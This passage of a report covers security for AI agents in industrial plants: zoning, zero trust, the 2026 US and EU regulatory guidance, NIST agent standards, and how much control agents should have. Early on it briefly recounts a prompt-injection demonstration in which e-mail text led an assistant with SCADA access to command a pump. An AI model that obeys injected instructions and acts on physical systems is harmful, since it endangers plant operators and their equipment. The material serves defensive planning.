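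For the curing oven, the PLC and its sensors might form one zone, while the safety interlock, the historian, the agent's server and the office network each have their own. The conduit from the agent to the PLC could carry only changes to the target temperature, and the agent would have no conduit to the interlock. An intruder who took over the agent's server could then set a wrong temperature within the range the PLC accepts but couldn't rewrite the PLC's program.

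An agent is an awkward fit because it needs many conduits to be useful. A false instruction can arrive as ordinary text through one permitted conduit and leave as an ordinary command through another. In the pump demonstration, one assistant had access to both e-mail and SCADA, so a firewall between computers could not separate them. A cautious engineer would trust an agent no more than the least trusted material it reads, and so would not give any agent that reads e-mail from outside a conduit for writing to the PLC.

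### Zero trust in a plant

Zones can encourage people to trust whatever is already inside them. A zero trust system does not accept a request just because of where it comes from. It checks the sender's identity, the context and the risk for each request, and the plant prepares as if an intruder had already got in.

The April 2026 guide comes from CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. They consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the office version of zero trust wholesale to OT, where old devices may not support logins and a scan can knock equipment offline. They don't discuss AI agents, but some of their advice suits agents well, such as setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The oven's agent could then only read the current temperature and change the target temperature.

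The guidance also insists on emergency access. If the normal login system fails, operators need documented accounts that still work, and these should be short-lived and closely audited. The accounts are an obvious target for attackers, but without them a security failure could lock operators out of a dangerous process.

The agencies prioritize signing messages over encrypting them. Most OT networks do neither. An expired certificate can stop an encrypted connection and halt production, but a controller can still read an unencrypted message when it can't check the signature. This priority puts integrity and availability above confidentiality, as factories usually do. The agencies still require encryption for data entering or leaving the control network, which would include the oven agent's requests to a supplier's model.

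An identity check, like a signature, doesn't stop an agent that has been fooled. Checking context could help in a case like the pump, but the checking program needs a reliable record of the current task. The agent's own account of its task isn't reliable enough if an attacker may have influenced it.

### What the law required by December 2026

Both US-led guides are voluntary. Some American sectors, such as the bulk power grid, have binding rules, and the guides do not add to them. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act create duties that mainly affect makers. Most of these duties had not yet taken effect. The table gives the AI Act's dates as amended in July 2026 and the other two laws' dates as originally adopted.

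| EU law | Who has the duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly makers of hardware and software | Reporting from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Mainly makers of machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Developers and users | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | Developers and users | 2 August 2028 |

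The Cyber Resilience Act has the broadest security requirements of these. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Once the remaining duties apply, they will also have to fix flaws throughout a support period and draw up an SBOM. The Act doesn't require them to publish the SBOM, so a plant that wants to search it should still ask for it in the contract, as CISA advises.

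The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. An attack that made the oven's coating brittle would create scrap but no hazard, so a machine could comply and still be easy to sabotage.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which include human oversight and protection against poisoned data and manipulated inputs, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The law firm Garrigues reports that the EU published the amendment changing this date only on 24 July, to take effect three days later. The new dates appear in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

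According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used in critical infrastructure fall under the December 2027 date. This category covers safety components in services such as water, gas and electricity, so the oven's agent would not belong in it. The European Parliament describes a narrower definition of "safety component" in the amended law. A water company that follows CISA's advice to keep LLMs out of safety decisions may have few duties for them under this category.

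Separately from the guidance, the EU's NIS2 directive requires many larger organisations, including some manufacturers, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they use AI. The directive applies through national laws.

### How far NIST's agent standards had come

CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. NIST began work on standards for agents in February 2026, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST accepted public comments on agent security until 9 March and planned meetings from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors.

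The work on identity is the most relevant to a plant, which must know which agent sent a command and on whose authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and NIST took comments on it until 2 April. Drawing on those comments, NIST later observed that many of the problems had existed in identity systems for decades. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series.

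On 9 November, NIST also released *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI (Hamin, 2026). It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary and may not formally belong to the initiative. All these documents are proposals, blog posts or drafts, so a factory buying an agent could not yet use any of them as a finished standard.

### How much control agents should have

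Siemens took a more relaxed position about six months before the joint guidance. In Help Net Security's *How AI agents reshape industrial automation and risk management* (2025), Michael Metzler, a Siemens vice president responsible for industrial cybersecurity, argued that agents fit within the layered defences that industry already builds on IEC 62443. Siemens' *Industrial Cybersecurity* describes these layers as plant, network and system security.

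There is a good case for this view, because a locked cabinet, a firewall and a PLC's limits restrict a command whether it comes from a person, an ordinary program or an agent. Engineers already know how to maintain these layers, and separate rules for AI could leave gaps between the two sets. Metzler also described controls on the agents themselves. A central program activates only the agents a task needs, users choose which agents to deploy, and developers test prompts and responses before shipping.

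The agencies argue for tighter limits because of what can go wrong inside those layers. An active system can make a problem worse before anyone notices, and engineers may be unable to reconstruct why an LLM took an action. Adding AI also creates new ways for the plant to fail. A firewall won't block a bad temperature setting if it is within the permitted range.

The two sides also agree on some points. Metzler supported keeping humans in the loop and starting with non-critical processes, and the agencies want AI security built into existing frameworks. They differ mainly over how much autonomy AI should have by default. Metzler described semi-autonomous agents working within guardrails, while the agencies want active control without a person to remain limited. Their incentives also differ, since Siemens sells automation and the agencies don't bear the production losses that a cautious rule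 may cause.

In a later interview, Help Net Security's *AI-driven threats are heading straight for the factory floor*, Siemens's chief cybersecurity officer, Natalia Oropeza, says that static defences are no longer enough. She was answering a question about attackers who use AI, so her answer doesn't establish a change in Siemens's position or settle how much control a plant should give its own agents.

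The experiments partly support both sides. The pump demonstration supports the agencies' position, since the layers around the model failed to block the command. But the tool filter that Chen and colleagues tested stopped nearly all attacks, which suggests that a well-placed layer can be very effective. A blanket ban on active control would also have denied the Fadhili gas plant the savings from Yokogawa's agents, although the company reported only the agents' efficiency, not how they performed under attack.

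The agencies report no measurements of whether plants that follow their advice suffer fewer attacks or less damage. Some of the advice, such as using links that carry data only outwards, hardly needs a trial, because an intruder can't send commands through such a link. Human approval does need testing, because its value depends on how carefully operators read requests after seeing many in a day. Comparing plants that use it with plants that don't could mislead, because the more cautious plants probably also have better staff and equipment. A plant could learn more by running drills that mix harmless but wrong proposals with the agent's real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones its operators approve.
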